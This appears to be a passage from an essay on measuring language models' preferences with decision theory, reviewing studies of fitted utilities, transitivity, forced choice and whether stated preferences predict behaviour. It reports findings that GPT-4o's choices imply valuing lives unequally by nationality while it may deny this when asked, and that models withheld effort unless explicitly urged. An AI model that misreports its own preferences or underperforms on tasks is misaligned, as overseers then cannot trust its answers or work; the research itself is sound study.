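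Mazeika and colleagues made this comparison for lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. They also tested uncertain events without stated probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by their probabilities. This is Jeffrey's averaging condition, though they don't call it that. The gap shrank here too, with a correlation of −0.68. More capable models therefore come closer to expected utility, but this doesn't show that any of them satisfies the axioms.

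### What the list covers

Asking a language model about hypothetical outcomes does help with the acts that the delivery robot lacks. Savage needed constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, to rank outcomes independently of the state. The answer that on-time delivery is better than late delivery gives such a ranking directly, since it compares two outcomes without mentioning the weather.

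But a list of 500 outcomes covers few of the conceivable acts, which number 500² = 250,000 with two states and about 10²⁷ with ten. To calculate values for the rest, a theorist must assume that the model obeys expected utility and find out its probabilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then look for the costs that best explain the decisions. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient when it estimates a 30% chance of illness, but not when it estimates 20%. If it minimises expected cost, the cost it assigns to an unnecessary treatment must be between 0.25 and 0.43 times the cost it assigns to a missed illness.

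The 92% accuracy doesn't extend to new outcomes either, because the left-out pairs were new combinations of familiar outcomes, each of which appeared in about 36 of the fitted comparisons on average. An outcome outside the list has no fitted utility. Mazeika and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while the model processes the outcome's description. The probes' accuracy was close to chance for small models and approached that of the fitted utilities for larger ones. A probe could in principle estimate the utility of an outcome that was in no comparison, but the estimate would still need checking against the model's choices.

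The descriptions are also closer to Jeffrey's propositions than to Savage's outcomes. "You receive a horse" doesn't specify whether you have anywhere to keep it. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers depend on what it already believes, so a model that thought cancer had been cured might put a low value on news of a cure. Its answers could change with its beliefs even if its values stayed the same.

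### Wording and noise

The rankings changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long passages of software code. Within both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

Changes that suggest a reason for choosing have larger effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice that included a premium product and varied the story around it. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cues suggested pleasure as when they suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. A treat might reasonably count as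 a different outcome from a normal purchase, but it is harder to see why using a gift card should. A theorist who counts the outcome as different whenever such a cue changes can fit any answers, as with Allais's lotteries.

A Thurstonian model treats the remaining inconsistency as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings better predict the choices of the language model gpt-oss-20b on the Moral Machine dataset, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Those choices violated *strong stochastic transitivity*, the paper's test of the single-ranking account. Under this rule, a language model that chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, each at least half the time, should choose *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

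The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can break this rule, however, because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Let *x*, *y* and *z* have means of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for *x* and 0.5 for the others. The formula then gives *x* over *y* 63% of the time, *y* over *z* 92% and *x* over *z* only 74%, even though the means form a single ranking. Answers that break the rule therefore rule out equal noise around one ranking, but they could still come from one ranking with unequal noise.

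In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so this doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4o's own choices. But the answers show that a language model can discuss preferences fluently without drawing on one stable utility function.

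### When a model may decline to choose

A forced choice produces an answer whether or not the model has a preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", even when the options were swapped. It had a definite preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the same label as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit much better across many models.

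The better fit is a good reason to average, but the habit of answering "A" could equally reflect a preference gap. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it had a gap, it might still answer "A" at $3,100 and $3,500. Choices at $1,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to distinguish indifference from a gap. The fitted utilities cannot represent a gap because they assign every outcome a number, making every pair comparable. The completeness of these preferences therefore comes partly from the questionnaire.

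Drawing on studies of people, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly argues that a forced answer can hide indifference or a conflict between priorities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the way researchers ask also affects how far a model's stated preferences differ from those its choices reveal.

Letting a model decline to choose wouldn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. Developers train models to avoid explicit value judgements, which makes their answers evasive, and *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choice as a way around this. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that it may deny any such preference when asked outright. We can't tell from either method alone which answer would guide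 the model's actions.

### Comparing answers with actions

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, though these questions were still hypothetical. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models work harder for outcomes they favor in their answers. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the forced choices, with outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality or adopting a policy. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every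 model and type of outcome.

Each model was then asked to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition, and told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

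| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| explicit appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

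Appeals for effort improved the writing, so the models had not been doing their best without them. Offering preferred outcomes as prizes did no better than running the same competition without the appeal. These results can't be explained by assuming that effort has no downside for the models, since an expected utility maximiser would then do its best for a large prize and a small one alike. If effort does have a downside, a maximiser should put in more of it for a better prize.

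A more serious objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. An agent that considers a promise fictional has no reason to write better because of it, whatever its utilities. Promises of harmful outcomes did lower quality, so the models were responding to them, but training to avoid anything harmful could produce that response even if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the newest frontier models because of the cost. Their experiment is strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as incentives in this setting, but weaker evidence about agents that can observe the consequences of their actions.

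Answers predict some other kinds of behaviour better. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five frontier models with highly consistent stated preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals followed those preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The match with donation advice is unsurprising, because advising someone where to donate resembles saying which recipient is better.

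The most direct comparison would present the same pairs of options as real choices and as hypothetical questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers the real choices, because it required 20 models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences, and tended to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations. Asking them about the same pairs hypothetically would test whether their answers extend the ranking shown by their choices.

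### The comparison with people

Those who defend asking models about hypothetical outcomes can reply that economists and psychologists also measure human preferences with hypothetical questions. If such answers are good enough for people, it seems unfair to reject them for machines. People's actions also differ from their answers, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes in comparing the principles models state with their choices in detailed scenarios.

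The reply shows that hypothetical answers have some value, but researchers trust particular questionnaires for people partly because they have compared the answers with behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for the standard questionnaires on social preferences, only experiments on humans have established the link with behaviour in strategic games. It looks for the same link in language models and doesn't find it. The models' questionnaire answers implied higher weights on a partner's payoff and on the environment than their choices in games did. Every model gave the environment a high weight in the questionnaire and a substantially lower one in the games. The two methods agreed on inequality, which had a weight close to zero in both.

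A model's answers may also depend on the role it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* studied how Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks. Their preferences can change radically with the persona a prompt gives them, and a pattern of internal activity tracks these shifts. This suggests that the choices reflect something more systematic than surface wording, but also that one persona's answer may not predict what another will do.

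To test whether the purchasing agent's answers about East are reliable, an observer should therefore question it under the instructions it works with. The observer could also ask it to choose between North and South and compare its answers with its past orders. After connecting it to East, the observer could check whether it orders as it said it would. If its orders matched its answers for several new suppliers, that would support trusting its answers about the next one, but not its answers about acts that nobody can ever offer it.
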